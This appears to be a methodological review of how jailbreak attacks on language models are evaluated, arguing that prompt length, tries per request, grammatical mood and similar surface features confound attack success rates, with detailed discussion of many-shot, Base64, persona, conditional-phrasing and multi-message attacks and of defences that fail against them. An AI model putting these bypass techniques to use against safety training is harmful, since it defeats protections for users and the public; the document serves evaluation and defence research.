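# Surface-feature confounds in evaluations of adversarial attacks on language models

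## What an attack evaluation measures and how a confound enters

A large language model is a program that takes in a prompt and writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies that offer these models to the public train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud, weapons or breaking into computers. An adversarial attack is a change to the model's input meant to defeat this training. Researchers have published many such attacks and compare them mostly by how often each one works.

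Attacks usually come with an explanation of why the model complied, for example because the attacker gave it a role to play, set the request inside a story, or argued that the request was legitimate. The explanation may be right, but a request inside a story is also longer than the bare request, often has a different grammatical form, and is surrounded by many words that the bare request lacks. Any of these differences could have made the model comply. A confound is a difference like these, besides the one named in the explanation, that could account for the result by itself.

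An attack may succeed because of a semantic manipulation or because of a surface feature. A semantic manipulation is a change to a prompt's content, such as an added role, justification or argument, which the attack's inventors credit for its success. A surface feature is a property of the text, such as its length, word order, grammatical mood, formatting or choice of words, that a tester can change while keeping the request the same.

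### How an evaluation runs

After a model has learned to predict text, its developers train it further, often on human ratings of its answers, to recognise and decline harmful requests. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) call the result a "refusal mechanism" in *HarmBench*, a standard test of attacks and defences. A jailbreak is a user prompt meant to make a model answer a request it was trained to refuse.

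Prompt injection, by contrast, is an instruction hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page, and meant to redirect the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, also treats direct prompting attacks and indirect prompt injection separately. Usage is loose, though. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a study of 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online, lists "prompt injection" among the strategies used within jailbreaks.

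To evaluate a jailbreak, the tester starts with a set of harmful requests. HarmBench has 510, of which 400 are text only and 110 come with an image. The tester sends each request to the model in its plain form (the baseline prompt) and again after the attack has altered it (the attacked prompt). The model writes one or more responses to each prompt. Most deployed systems choose tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. A judge then decides whether each response gives the harmful help requested. The judge can be a person, a second language model, or a crude program that searches the response for stock refusal phrases.

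The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of harmful requests to which the model gives a response that the judge marks as harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set the pieces out in a notation that is useful here. In the simple case of one response per request:

ASR(τ) = (1/N) × Σ J( L(τ(Pᵢ)); Pᵢ )

P₁ to P_N are the plain requests, τ is the transformation the attack applies to each, L is the model, and J is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. The baseline ASR comes from the same formula with a τ that leaves each request unchanged. The reported effect of an attack is the attacked ASR minus the baseline ASR.

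That subtraction is informative only if everything except τ stays fixed, and often it does not. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the response's token limit, with the attack unchanged, could move the ASR by up to 30% under the phrase-matching judges of earlier work. Judges also make mistakes, and procedures for counting attempts differ, a problem that *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) examines at length.

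The number of tries per request can strongly affect the measured success rate. Some studies report ASR@k, which counts a request as a success if at least one of k tries succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a large comparison of jailbreaks in which each attack had about 50 tries per request, while the plain requests had one. For Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta, that comparison reported a success rate of 0.31 for the plain requests and 0.88 for the best attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain requests 50 times each, with very random token sampling, and reached 0.83 without an attack. They used a different judge, so 0.83 and 0.88 are not strictly comparable. Still, most of the increase that a reader would have attributed to the jailbreak seems to have been achievable by repeating the plain requests.

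They liken this to a drug trial that compares two-year survival under the new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. No medical journal would accept that comparison. This confound is easy to remove by giving both arms the same follow-up period or, in an attack evaluation, the same number of tries, but confounds inside the prompt are harder to remove.

### One edit changes many things

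If the tester fixes the model, the judge, the response length and the number of tries, only τ still varies, but τ combines several properties of the prompt. *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (2026) codes jailbreak prompts for more than twenty properties, including the length of the template, the language, whether there is a character and what kind, the number of steps in the task and the amount of background information. An attack that adds a persona will typically change several of these together.

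Length is the clearest example. The jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected averaged 555 tokens, 1.5 times the length of ordinary prompts shared on the same kinds of site. They are much longer still than a bare harmful request, which is often a single sentence. *LatentBreak* (2025) also found large differences in prompt length between attack methods, and pointed out that existing benchmarks ignore them even though longer jailbreaks generally succeed more often.

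Some definitions make the confound harder to see. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) calls a jailbreak semantic when it is fluent, ordinary-looking language and no short stretch of it can be removed to disarm it, "because the adversarial content is the propositional content of the prompt itself". A tester can check both conditions, but they do not establish the causal claim given as the reason for them. A prompt could meet both conditions and still succeed because it is 500 tokens long.

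### An invented example

Suppose a tester sends a set of plain harmful requests to a model, and 5% succeed. The tester then sets the same requests inside a 300-word story, and 45% succeed. The tester would naturally report that fiction raises the success rate by 40 percentage points.

The tester now adds a third condition, setting the requests inside 300 words of neutral text, such as a passage on the history of a canal, and 38% succeed. The canal passage is a length-matched control, a prompt with as many tokens as the attack but without the content said to cause its success. (Strictly, the tester should match tokens and not words, since the same number of words can split into different numbers of tokens.) Of the 40-point increase, 33 points appear without the story, so only 7 can be attributed to it.

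Even those 7 points need a further control, because the canal passage may differ from the story in ways unrelated to fiction. The story probably has dialogue, and the request may appear in it as a line of speech, while in the canal passage it stands alone as an instruction. The request may also come in the middle of the story but at the end of the passage, and the vocabulary differs. Any of these differences might produce the 7 points. They might also hide a bigger effect. If a dry historical passage makes the request look like homework, the passage itself makes the model more likely to comply, and the comparison underestimates the story's effect.

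The gap could also be due to chance. With 100 requests per condition, and if the conditions are treated as independent samples, a 7-point gap has a 95% interval of about −7 to +21 points, so the tester could not rule out that the story adds nothing.

The tester also hasn't shown that length explains the other 33 points. The control shows only that a story isn't needed to produce them. The effects of length and story may not add up, since a story might help a short prompt a lot and a long one hardly at all. A factorial design, which tests every combination of features, can check for this.

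Something similar happened with attacks written in Chinese dialects. *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes a method that rewrites harmful requests in a dialect or in classical Chinese, adds a cultural frame, and automatically searches a bank of strategies. The method succeeded on all 50 requests in each of three language varieties, against both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Reasoner. An obvious explanation is that the models' refusal training covers dialect poorly.

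The ablation, which removed parts of the method one at a time, is evidence against the dialect being the cause. Without the search, translation into Mandarin or a dialect succeeded between 0% and 8% of the time. With the search but in Standard Mandarin, the rate was 98–100%. So the search accounted for nearly all of the attack's success, and the dialect could be dropped with almost no loss. The dialect was a surface feature that looked like the cause, and a reader might have taken the search, the real cause, for a procedural detail.

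### The same mistake before chatbots

Researchers in language processing ran into this problem years earlier, when they were asking a different question, whether a high test score showed that a model had understood the text. The best-known cases come from natural language inference, a task in which a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

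Crowd workers wrote the largest datasets for natural language inference by reading a premise and writing one hypothesis for each label. By 2018, good models got about 86% right on one of these datasets, SNLI, and appeared to be reasoning about how two sentences relate. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone. It scored 67.0%, although without the premise it had no relation to reason about and should have done little better than the 34.3% scored by always guessing the most common label.

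The workers had left clues, which the paper calls annotation artifacts. To write a contradiction quickly, people used words like "nobody" and "no". To write something that followed from the premise, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". Length was also a clue: the median neutral hypothesis had 9 tokens, while 60% of entailed ones had 7 or fewer. When Gururangan and colleagues re-scored the strongest of three published models on only the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong, its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 72.7%. This is still far above chance, so the model had learned something beyond the artifacts, but less than its original score suggested.

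Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. Their hypothesis-only model did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them, with 69.0% on SNLI, and on one it beat the best published result for systems that read both sentences. On the other four it did no better than guessing the most common label, which is reassuring because a control that found a fault in every dataset would be no use. They asked that future dataset reports include the baseline, and it is still used. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) builds one on a modern pretrained model. The same sort of leak exists outside inference. Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023), in *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation*, report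 that a model trained on SWAG, where the system picks the most likely of four endings to a scene, gets 60% right without the scene's main sentence.

Removing part of the input shows that clues exist, but not which clue a model uses when it has the whole input. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested one possible clue directly in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge." A model could get this right by understanding the passive voice, or by answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. In the training data for MNLI, a successor to SNLI, this shortcut gave the right answer in 2,158 cases and the wrong one in 261.

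McCoy and colleagues needed sentences for which the two explanations predict different answers. For example, "The actor was paid by the judge" contains every word of "The actor paid the judge" but does not imply it. Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 examples built from templates. The shortcut, or a narrower version of it, gives the right answer on half of them and the wrong answer on the rest. Four models that scored well on MNLI were almost always right on the first half but mostly scored below 10% on the second, where random guessing would give 50%. BERT, then the state of the art, scored 0% on sentences that only swapped the subject and object. Crowd workers found HANS harder than MNLI, but they did about equally well on both halves (75% and 77%), so difficulty alone cannot explain the gap in the models' scores.

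HANS is the closest of these cases to what an attack study needs. It holds the vocabulary nearly constant and varies the meaning.

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, attacked sixteen systems that answered questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Before the attack, the systems averaged 75% on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. Jia and Liang then appended to each paragraph a sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. For a question about a quarterback in one championship game, for example, the new sentence mentioned a different quarterback in a made-up game. The average F1 fell to 36%. This suggested that the systems, which had seemed to find the sentence that answers the question, were finding the one that shares words with it.

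A distractor did not have to mean anything to work. On four of the models, grammatical distractors cut the average from 75.7% to 31.3%, while ten-word strings with no grammar or content, many of whose words came from the question, cut it to 6.7%. This difference does not establish that gibberish is the stronger attack in general, because Jia and Liang found those strings by querying the model repeatedly but chose the grammatical sentences from at most five candidates. The amount of search is a confound, as it was with the dialects.

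### What a wrong explanation costs

A developer who misunderstands why an attack works may build a defence that doesn't address the cause. Jia and Liang retrained one of their models on paragraphs with distractor sentences, and its score on attacked paragraphs rose from 34.8% to 70.4%, close to the original model's 75.8% on clean ones. This test alone would have made the defence look effective, but the retrained model scored only 39.2% when they moved the distractor from the end of the paragraph to the start and used new false answers. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject a few names that had appeared as false answers in training.

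Retraining on HANS-like sentences went better, though here too BERT seems to have picked up a new shortcut. In one experiment, the added data included passive premises with hypotheses that did not follow from them, but none with hypotheses that did. The model then got every passive example wrong when the hypothesis did follow, as if a passive premise signaled non-entailment. Gururangan and colleagues had warned of this problem. Deleting every contradiction that contains the word "no" makes "no" a clue to the other two labels.

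In the invented example, a developer who trusts the 40-point headline figure would train the model to respond more cautiously to fiction. That would remove at most the 7 points due to the story, and the canal passage would still work.

The opposite error is to call a model safe because it refused one phrasing. Shen and colleagues found that after OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the jailbreak prompts in their collection succeeded less than a tenth of the time, and they inferred that OpenAI had added a safeguard. They then changed some of the words in the most effective prompts, which had an ASR of 0.477 on the new version. The ASR rose to 0.517 with 1% of the words changed, 0.778 with 5%, and 0.857 with 10%. The altered prompts kept the same strategy, so the safeguard presumably depended in good part on exact wording. Testing only the original prompts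 would have given a success rate a little over half of what the same attacks could reach.

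## Four views of why attacks succeed, and what each predicts

Researchers still disagree about why jailbreaks work. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the reasons "insufficiently understood". On the meaning view, the content of an attack misleads the model. On the form view, the model learned to refuse a narrow range of phrasings and often fails to refuse others. On the conjunction view, refusal requires both harmful content and a familiar form, so an attack can work by removing either. On the security view, the cause hardly matters, because any successful attack is a security failure.

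Much of this vocabulary comes from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt's *Jailbroken* (2023). They proposed two ways safety training can fail, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, and thought both occur.

### The meaning view

Competing objectives arise when a prompt sets a model's safety training against its training to predict text and follow instructions. One attack that Wei and colleagues tested gives the model rules that exclude the usual ways of refusing. The rules look harmless, so the model follows them, and once it has started to answer, its text-prediction training favours continuing. On this account, the attack works because the model can interpret the rules.

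Wei and colleagues checked this by inverting the rules, so that a ban on apologies became a suggestion to consider one. GPT-4 then gave no forbidden answer to any request in the dataset. The inverted prompt has nearly the same length, layout and vocabulary as the original, so these features are unlikely to explain the attack's success. But rules that invite an apology may push the model towards refusal, which would cancel a real effect of length or layout.

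Other attacks work through a role or a scenario. *Breaking the Assumptions*, an audit of six defences, tested semantic jailbreaks, which it defines as fluent and having no short removable part that carries the attack. It assesses fluency by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. The definition of semantic excludes attacks that append a machine-optimised string to a plain request, since deleting the string leaves only the request.

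The audit sent 100 jailbreak prompts to each of six models and fixed its predictions before inspecting the results. One defence deletes text from the end of a prompt and passes the shortened versions to a safety filter. If the attacks depended on a removable ending, deleting more text should have exposed the harmful request and lowered the ASR. The ASR was 13.16% whether the defence deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the tokens. Another defence rewrites the prompt with paraphrases, synonyms, summaries and similar changes. The mean ASR was 16.00% with this defence and 13.33% with no defence. Both results are what one would expect if the attacks work through the prompt's meaning.

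These results are weaker evidence than they seem. Deleting text from the end of a prompt cannot identify a removable part at the beginning. The shortened prompts went to a filter, so the flat ASR does not show that the models would have answered them. Four of the six models refused every undefended prompt, so the averages depend mostly on the other two. The audit also suggests that paraphrasing sometimes helped the attacker by producing wording that safety training had not covered, which is how the form view explains why attacks succeed.

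The meaning view is more specific about attacks made of examples. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), by Cem Anil and colleagues, describes prompts that begin with a long invented dialogue in which an assistant answers harmful questions. It proposes that these prompts work through in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Many-shot jailbreaking*, gives two reasons to believe this. Performance on harmless tasks improves with the number of examples along curves similar to those for the attack, and larger models, which tend to be better at in-context learning, are often easier to attack this way.

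*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) treats each example as evidence about whether the model should respond in a harmful or a safe mode. If the examples are independent, Bayes' rule gives:

log-odds(harmful mode, given the examples) = log-odds(harmful mode) + Σ log [ P(exampleᵢ | harmful mode) / P(exampleᵢ | safe mode) ]

The attack should therefore succeed more often as the number of harmful examples grows, with the gains levelling off as success becomes nearly certain. It should also succeed more often when the examples cover more topics, since repetitive examples add little new evidence. This last prediction is the most useful here because a tester can vary the topics while holding the prompt's length fixed.

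The details remain in dispute. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) found that other curves fit real models better than the power law Anil and colleagues derived from a toy model, and concluded that the toy model misses the real mechanism. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) showed in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* that format matters too. Denying the attacker the standard tags that mark who is speaking weakened the attack, although the examples had the same content. A central question in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) is still whether examples work through their content, their format or the task they imply.

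### The form view

In the mismatched generalisation view, attacks succeed because safety training covers much less than the vast and varied text from which a model learns language. The model can therefore understand many kinds of input that it never learned to refuse. The clearest case in Wei and colleagues is Base64, a standard way of encoding text as strings of letters, digits and symbols. GPT-4 could read requests in this encoding and answered some that it was trained to refuse, even though the encoding adds no persona or argument that could have persuaded it.

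*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) generalises the point and calls jailbreaking "a failure of invariance", in which the harmful intent stays the same and the surface changes. But it counts role play and hypothetical scenarios as surface, while the audit counts them as meaning. The two views therefore disagree partly about what counts as surface.

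Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) make the form view testable in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*. They pair each prompt with another that has the same meaning but a different structure. For example, one prompt may put the text in a single message while the other spreads it over several. A system passes if a safe response to one prompt in a pair guarantees a safe response to the other.

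Current systems did not pass the test. On average, attacks in a single message succeeded 21.0% of the time and their multi-message versions 24.1%. The two formats differed more than these averages suggest. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only when split across messages and 8.3% only when sent in a single message. When the request was written inside images, attacks succeeded 28.4% of the time with several images and 16.4% with one.

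Random sampling would produce some of this disagreement. The Opus percentages probably also rest on few successes. The image result is harder to explain by chance, because it is an average across several models and repeated runs of a large set of prompts.

Unfamiliar form can also lower the ASR for a reason unrelated to safety, because a model that cannot read a request will not fulfil it. Broomfield and colleagues found that image attacks succeeded less often in Welsh and Tamil than in English (8.58% against 22.35%), but the models properly understood only 2.83% of the Welsh and Tamil instructions in images.

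Broomfield and colleagues do not claim that form explains every jailbreak. They exclude attacks based on competing objectives, which can greatly change a prompt's meaning.

### The conjunction view

Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, describe refusal as a "Soft AND-Gate" that responds to harmful content and command form together. They rewrote harmful commands as questions, conditionals and other constructions, and all 16 models they tested complied more often with at least one of these than with the original commands. The form view also predicts this result. But if command form were enough to trigger refusal, models would refuse ordinary commands too. In a control with 60 everyday prompts, three models refused 1% of the time or less.

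The conjunction view requires that a model can detect harm and still not refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that some jailbreaks suppress the internal signal for refusal without fully reversing the model's judgement that the request is harmful. *HARC* (2026) found that the harmfulness and refusal signals diverge in certain layers of the models it examined, and hypothesises that some attacks exploit this divergence.

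The gate could be a sum with a threshold rather than a literal AND. Suppose harmful content adds 6 points to a refusal score, a command form adds 4, and the model refuses at 8 or more. It refuses a harmful command (10) but answers a harmful question (6) and a harmless command (4). Both features look necessary, although the model only adds their points. If the content were harmful enough to add 9 points, the model would refuse it in any form, which would explain why models still refuse many harmful questions.

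An attacker needs to defeat only one of the gate's conditions. A persona might make the request look harmless, while conditional phrasing might keep it from looking like a command.

### What the three explanations predict

Suppose an attack places a harmful request inside a frame, such as a persona or a story. The table gives the expected effect of four changes. Replacing or scrambling the frame leaves the request intact and readable.

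| Change | Meaning view | Form view | Conjunction view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text of equal length replaces the frame | ASR falls to about the plain-request baseline | ASR stays high if length made the prompt unfamiliar; falls if another feature of the frame did | ASR falls if the frame made the request look harmless; stays high if length made the prompt unfamiliar |
| The frame's words appear in random order | ASR falls to about baseline, unless single words carry the message | ASR stays high or rises, since the text is now even less familiar | ASR falls if the frame disguised the harm; otherwise stays high |
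| A paraphrase replaces the whole attack | Little change | ASR rises or falls with the unfamiliarity of the new wording | ASR changes if the new wording is more or less familiar, or exposes the harm |
| The request takes another grammatical form | Little change | ASR rises as the request moves away from forms common in safety training | Same as the form view for harmful requests; harmless ones get answers in any form |

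A high ASR with neutral text is strong evidence against the meaning view. A low ASR is much weaker evidence against the form view, because the neutral text may match the attack's form only in length.

The conjunction view fits several outcomes in the table, which makes it hard to refute with attacks alone. To test it properly, researchers also need harmless requests in both familiar and unfamiliar forms, to see whether form matters only when the content is harmful. Different views may also be right about different attacks, since Base64 and an invented dialogue of a hundred examples could work for different reasons.

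### Features that are both form and meaning

The table's last row assumes that a tester can change a request's grammar without changing its meaning, which is often doubtful. *HarmPot* (2024), a scheme for annotating harmful social media posts, cites a definition of grammatical mood as a "grammatical reflection of the speaker's purpose in speaking". If that definition is right, changing a request's mood can change its apparent purpose.

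*Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of relationship advice from language models, gives a harmless example of someone who stays jealous despite a partner's reassurance. In one version the person asks whether to stop feeling this way. In another the person only says they don't know, which might be a bid for sympathy. A conditional version puts the jealousy after an "if", so it may be hypothetical. A model that answers these versions differently could be responding correctly to differences in meaning.

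The same doubt applies to harmful requests. Klerings and colleagues found that the conditional was the most successful form against all 16 models. This may be because conditionals are rare in safety training, as the form view holds, but a hypothetical question also expresses less intention to act than a command does. Klerings and colleagues suggest that commands and plain statements may both express harmful intent more explicitly.

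Politeness, too, changes both the form of a request and what it conveys. "Could you pass me the salt please?" and "Pass me the salt" ask for the same thing, and *Tumbug* (2024), a proposal for representing knowledge in pictures, puts them at opposite ends of one spectrum of imperatives. The polite version is longer and has the form of a question, but it also expresses deference. Conversely, *MASSIVE* (2022), a multilingual dataset of commands to voice assistants, notes that a wish can carry the same weight as an imperative in the right context, despite its very different grammar. Making a request less explicit by replacing a blunt word with a vague one may remove a word that the model learned to refuse, but it also makes the purpose of the request less clear.

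Broomfield and colleagues concede that "there is no universal standard of semantic distance". They count two prompts as equivalent if both get the same label, safe or unsafe, and either the change between them reasonably preserves meaning or their embeddings (numerical summaries of a text) are close enough. Two prompts can get the same label even if one expresses a more explicit or serious intention. Splitting a text over several messages seems to meet the standard easily. Turning a command into a hypothetical question may not, so a tester who does this should have people compare the apparent intent of the two versions before attributing the result to grammar.

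### The security view

A tester can show that a weakness exists without knowing why the prompt works. An attacker does not need to know why either, and a developer has to deal with the weakness regardless. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers whether any prompting could get a model to produce a given harmful output. If a test wrongly reports that output with probability ε, a reproduced finding multiplies the odds that the model can produce it by 1/ε, or by 100 when ε is 1%. For a rare output, a clean result on a fixed set of prompts barely changes the odds, because a model that can produce it would probably have passed too. To show that a weakness exists, the tester needs a reliable judge but no length-matched control.

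Claims about mechanism do need such a control, as the invented example of the story and the canal passage showed.

Someone choosing between two finished prompts for use on one model can go by attack success rate (ASR) alone. But researchers usually want to rank ideas, such as personas against arguments, and ASR alone can mislead them because one prompt may have scored higher only because it was 400 tokens longer.

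Researchers also use attacks to tell safe models from unsafe ones, and Kaur shows that a high ASR can be worthless for this. Suppose an attack succeeds on 90% of attempts against an unsafe model and 10% against an acceptably safe one. One failed attempt then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. If the rates are 90% and 85%, five failed attempts multiply the odds by only about 7.6, and if both rates are 90%, failed attempts don't change the odds at all. An ASR reported against an unsafe model gives only the first of these two rates, and the comparison also requires the rate against a safe model.

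The choice of a defence depends even more directly on the cause. SmoothLLM changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote over the responses. In its published results, it cut the ASR of one machine-optimised attack to below 1%, because machine-optimised strings are fragile. Against the fluent prompts in *Breaking the Assumptions*, the mean ASR was 13.33% without SmoothLLM and 15.17% with it, and on one model, Phi-4, it rose from 24% to 38%. A filter that looks for improbable text detected none of these attacks.

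Broomfield and colleagues chose a defence to fit their diagnosis. The model first restates the input as a plain English instruction, and the system blocks the input if the model refuses the restatement. Against two kinds of image attack on GPT-4o, this cut the ASR from 44% to 6%, while refusals of harmless inputs rose from 13% to 17%. The paraphrasing defence in the audit also rewrites prompts, but it did not help. The comparison is rough because the attacks and models differ, but the type of rewrite may help explain the results. The restatement keeps only the core request, whereas the audit's paraphrases are meant to keep the whole meaning and so keep the persona too.

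An ASR measured on one set of prompts also poorly predicts the ASR on new ones. Four models in *Breaking the Assumptions* refused all 100 single-message attacks, but when the attacks spread a harmful goal over four messages, their compliance rates ranged from 5.0% to 75.7%, even though the conversations were monitored. A tester who knew why attacks succeed would at least know where to look next. Klerings and colleagues suspected that the phrasing of safety examples was too uniform, and in a small training experiment they cut the ASR@10 for conditional requests from 85% to 8% by varying it. But the added examples used the same grammatical forms as the test, so the experiment doesn't show whether the protection would extend to other forms.

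## Prompt length

Most jailbreak prompts are much longer than the requests they contain. Many-shot attacks, which add a long series of example questions and answers, are an extreme case. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses many-shot prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, although the harmful questions in its main set of examples average only 21 tokens. When a model answers such a long prompt but not the bare question, the cause could be the length of the added text rather than its content.

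### Why the correlation proves little

Longer jailbreaks tend to succeed more often, but this could be true even if length itself had no effect. A longer prompt has room for more content, such as a role, a justification and a few examples, and any of these may be the cause. Attackers also lengthen prompts that fail. Someone whose two-line story gets a refusal may add detail until it gets an answer, so the long prompts in a collection may have gone through more trial and error. Collections may also leave out long prompts that work no better than short ones, because people have little reason to share them.

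In many-shot attacks, prompts with more examples are also longer. If a prompt has k examples averaging t tokens each, the examples take up about k × t tokens, so 512 examples of about 250 tokens each take up about 128,000 tokens. A graph of attack success against the number of examples is therefore also a graph of success against length. Anil and colleagues attributed the rising curve to in-context learning from the examples, but the same curve would appear if models refused less reliably after a lot of text, regardless of its content. Separating these explanations requires changing t, or keeping k and t fixed and changing the content of the examples, and Kim and colleagues did both.

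### The many-shot experiment

Each of Kim and colleagues' prompts consisted of an instruction, then filler, then a harmful question. The filler doubled in length at each step, up to 128,000 tokens. In the standard attack, it was 512 harmful questions with answers, taken from public datasets. In other versions, they replaced these with 512 ordinary questions and answers, an equal mix of harmful and ordinary ones, a single repeated example, essays by the investor Paul Graham, or lorem ipsum, a mock-Latin placeholder text. They used the lorem ipsum both as running prose and in question-and-answer form.

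The six main models were three from Meta's Llama family and three from Alibaba's Qwen family, all released in 2024. Kim and colleagues kept 50 requests for the test, after dropping any that Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 or GPT-4o answered when given an ordinary helpful-assistant instruction and no filler. They ran each condition five times, each with the examples in a new random order, and GPT-4o judged the responses.

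The five runs make the results look more precise than they are. They reuse the same 50 requests with random token sampling off, so the reported spread comes almost entirely from the order of the examples. Each request changes the ASR by two percentage points, and an ASR near 50% has a 95% interval of about ±14 points. The judge's instructions also focused on whether the model had accepted or rejected the request, so in some of the "successes" the model may have complied without giving a useful answer. Only large gaps deserve much weight, but the experiment produced many of them.

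Kim and colleagues first separated prompt length from the number of examples. With 128 harmful examples, Qwen2.5-7B had an ASR of 92% when each example was about 1,000 tokens long and 4% when each was about 250. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 88% and 4%. The number of examples therefore does not by itself determine ASR in these two models. These results don't yet show that length matters, because the longer examples also contain about four times as much harmful text. Testing the effect of length separately requires harmless filler.

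The table gives the ASR with about 128,000 tokens of each kind of filler. The standard attack worked well at this length on only two models, which are listed first. Llama-3.1-8B is one of the four on which it did not work well.

| Filler | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 2% |
| Harmful questions and answers | 87% | 85% | 0% |
| Safe questions and answers | 71% | 33% | 2% |
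| Equal mix of harmful and safe | 50% | 68% | 0% |
| One harmful example, repeated | 4% | 79% | 0% |
| One safe example, repeated | 8% | 85% | 1% |
| Mock Latin questions and answers | 10% | 76% | 4% |
| Essays | 68% | 15% | 0% |
| Mock Latin prose | 18% | 95% | 5% |

The results in the Llama-3.1-70B column count against the original explanation, that the attack works because the model learns to comply from harmful examples. The model should learn nothing from mock Latin, yet the ASR was 95% with mock Latin prose and 85% with harmful examples. Harmful examples therefore aren't necessary for the attack to work on that model at that length. Kim and colleagues conclude from this that context length is the primary factor and that the content of the filler has little influence.

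The prompts in every row below the first have roughly the same length. If length decided the outcome, the success rates in each column would be about equal. They range from 4% to 87% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 15% to 95% in Llama-3.1-70B, far more variation than chance would produce with 50 requests. Essays succeeded much more often than mock Latin prose in Qwen2.5-7B but much less often in Llama-3.1-70B. Neither in-context learning nor length predicts this reversal.

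### Longer was often safer

Attack success also did not rise steadily with length. With harmful examples, the ASR of Llama-3.1-70B rose from 3% without examples to 49% with two (about 500 tokens), fell to 0% with sixteen (about 4,000 tokens) and rose to 85% with 512. Kim and colleagues report this pattern of early vulnerability, decline and rebound near the maximum length across models. In four of the six, though, any rebound was negligible, and the ASR was lower with 512 harmful examples than with none. Essays gave a similar result in Llama-3.1-8B, where the ASR was 44% at about 8,000 tokens and 0% at 128,000.

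Another possible explanation is that the rebound depends on how full the context window is rather than on the number of tokens in it. Between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, the ASR rose from 7% to 87% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 4% to 85% in Llama-3.1-70B. Both models have a context window of 128,000 tokens.

Kim and colleagues also ran a few tests on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which has a far larger context window. Its attack success rate peaked at 46% with four harmful examples and was 31% with 512. Testing one model from another developer isn't enough to isolate the effect of window size. A proper test would give the same text to versions of one model with different context windows.

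The Gemini results are also evidence that the content of the examples matters. With 512 examples, the attack success rate (ASR) was 31% when the examples were harmful and varied, 3% when one safe example was repeated, and less than 1% when one harmful example was repeated. The ASR was 14% without any examples, so repeating a single example lowered it.

### Safe filler is not evidence against content

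Kim and colleagues report that safe examples often worked as well as harmful ones, or better. This holds for short prompts in the Llama models. With eight examples, Llama-3.1-70B had an ASR of 4% when the examples were harmful and 90% when they were safe. Kim and colleagues also write that safe examples did better in the Llama models at every length, but their figures contradict this for Llama-3.1-70B, where harmful examples did better from 128 examples on, most clearly at 512 (85% against 33%).

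The gap between 4% and 90% at equal length suggests that content matters, because the difference has to come from what the examples contain. Kim and colleagues instead read the success of safe examples as a sign that content matters little. Harmful examples may both show the model an assistant that complies and signal that something is wrong. Meta reported training Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks, so the second effect could well be stronger in this model.

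Results from the untuned version of Llama-3.1-8B support this reading. Before Meta trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, the model was more vulnerable after harmful examples and resisted well after safe ones, as in-context learning predicts. The tuned model showed the reverse pattern. Harmful examples had apparently become a cue to refuse, which is an effect of content, but the opposite of the one Anil and colleagues expected.

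The Bayesian account of in-context learning also predicts that harmful examples should work better when they cover more topics. Kim and colleagues compared six single-topic collections with the mixed one and found no consistent advantage for variety. With the context full, Qwen2.5-14B had an ASR of 14% after the mixed examples and between 32% and 72% after single-topic ones. This contradicts both the prediction and an earlier finding by Anil and colleagues. Kim and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because their own examples came from public datasets, whereas Anil and colleagues had a model write new ones.

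The comparison is also confounded, because the single-topic collections contained more examples than the mixed one, and the examples were shorter. It doesn't show that topic is unimportant, since the ASR of Llama-3.1-70B ranged from 43% with examples about discrimination to 100% with examples about crime.

Ordinary jailbreaks are a few hundred tokens long, so the left end of these curves is more relevant to them than the right. With no examples in the prompt, the ASR of Llama-3.1-70B was 3%. Adding one safe example, an ordinary question with an answer, raised it to 83%, and adding one harmful example raised it to 47%. One mock Latin example of similar length, about 250 tokens, left it at about 5%, so the extra length alone had almost no effect on this model.

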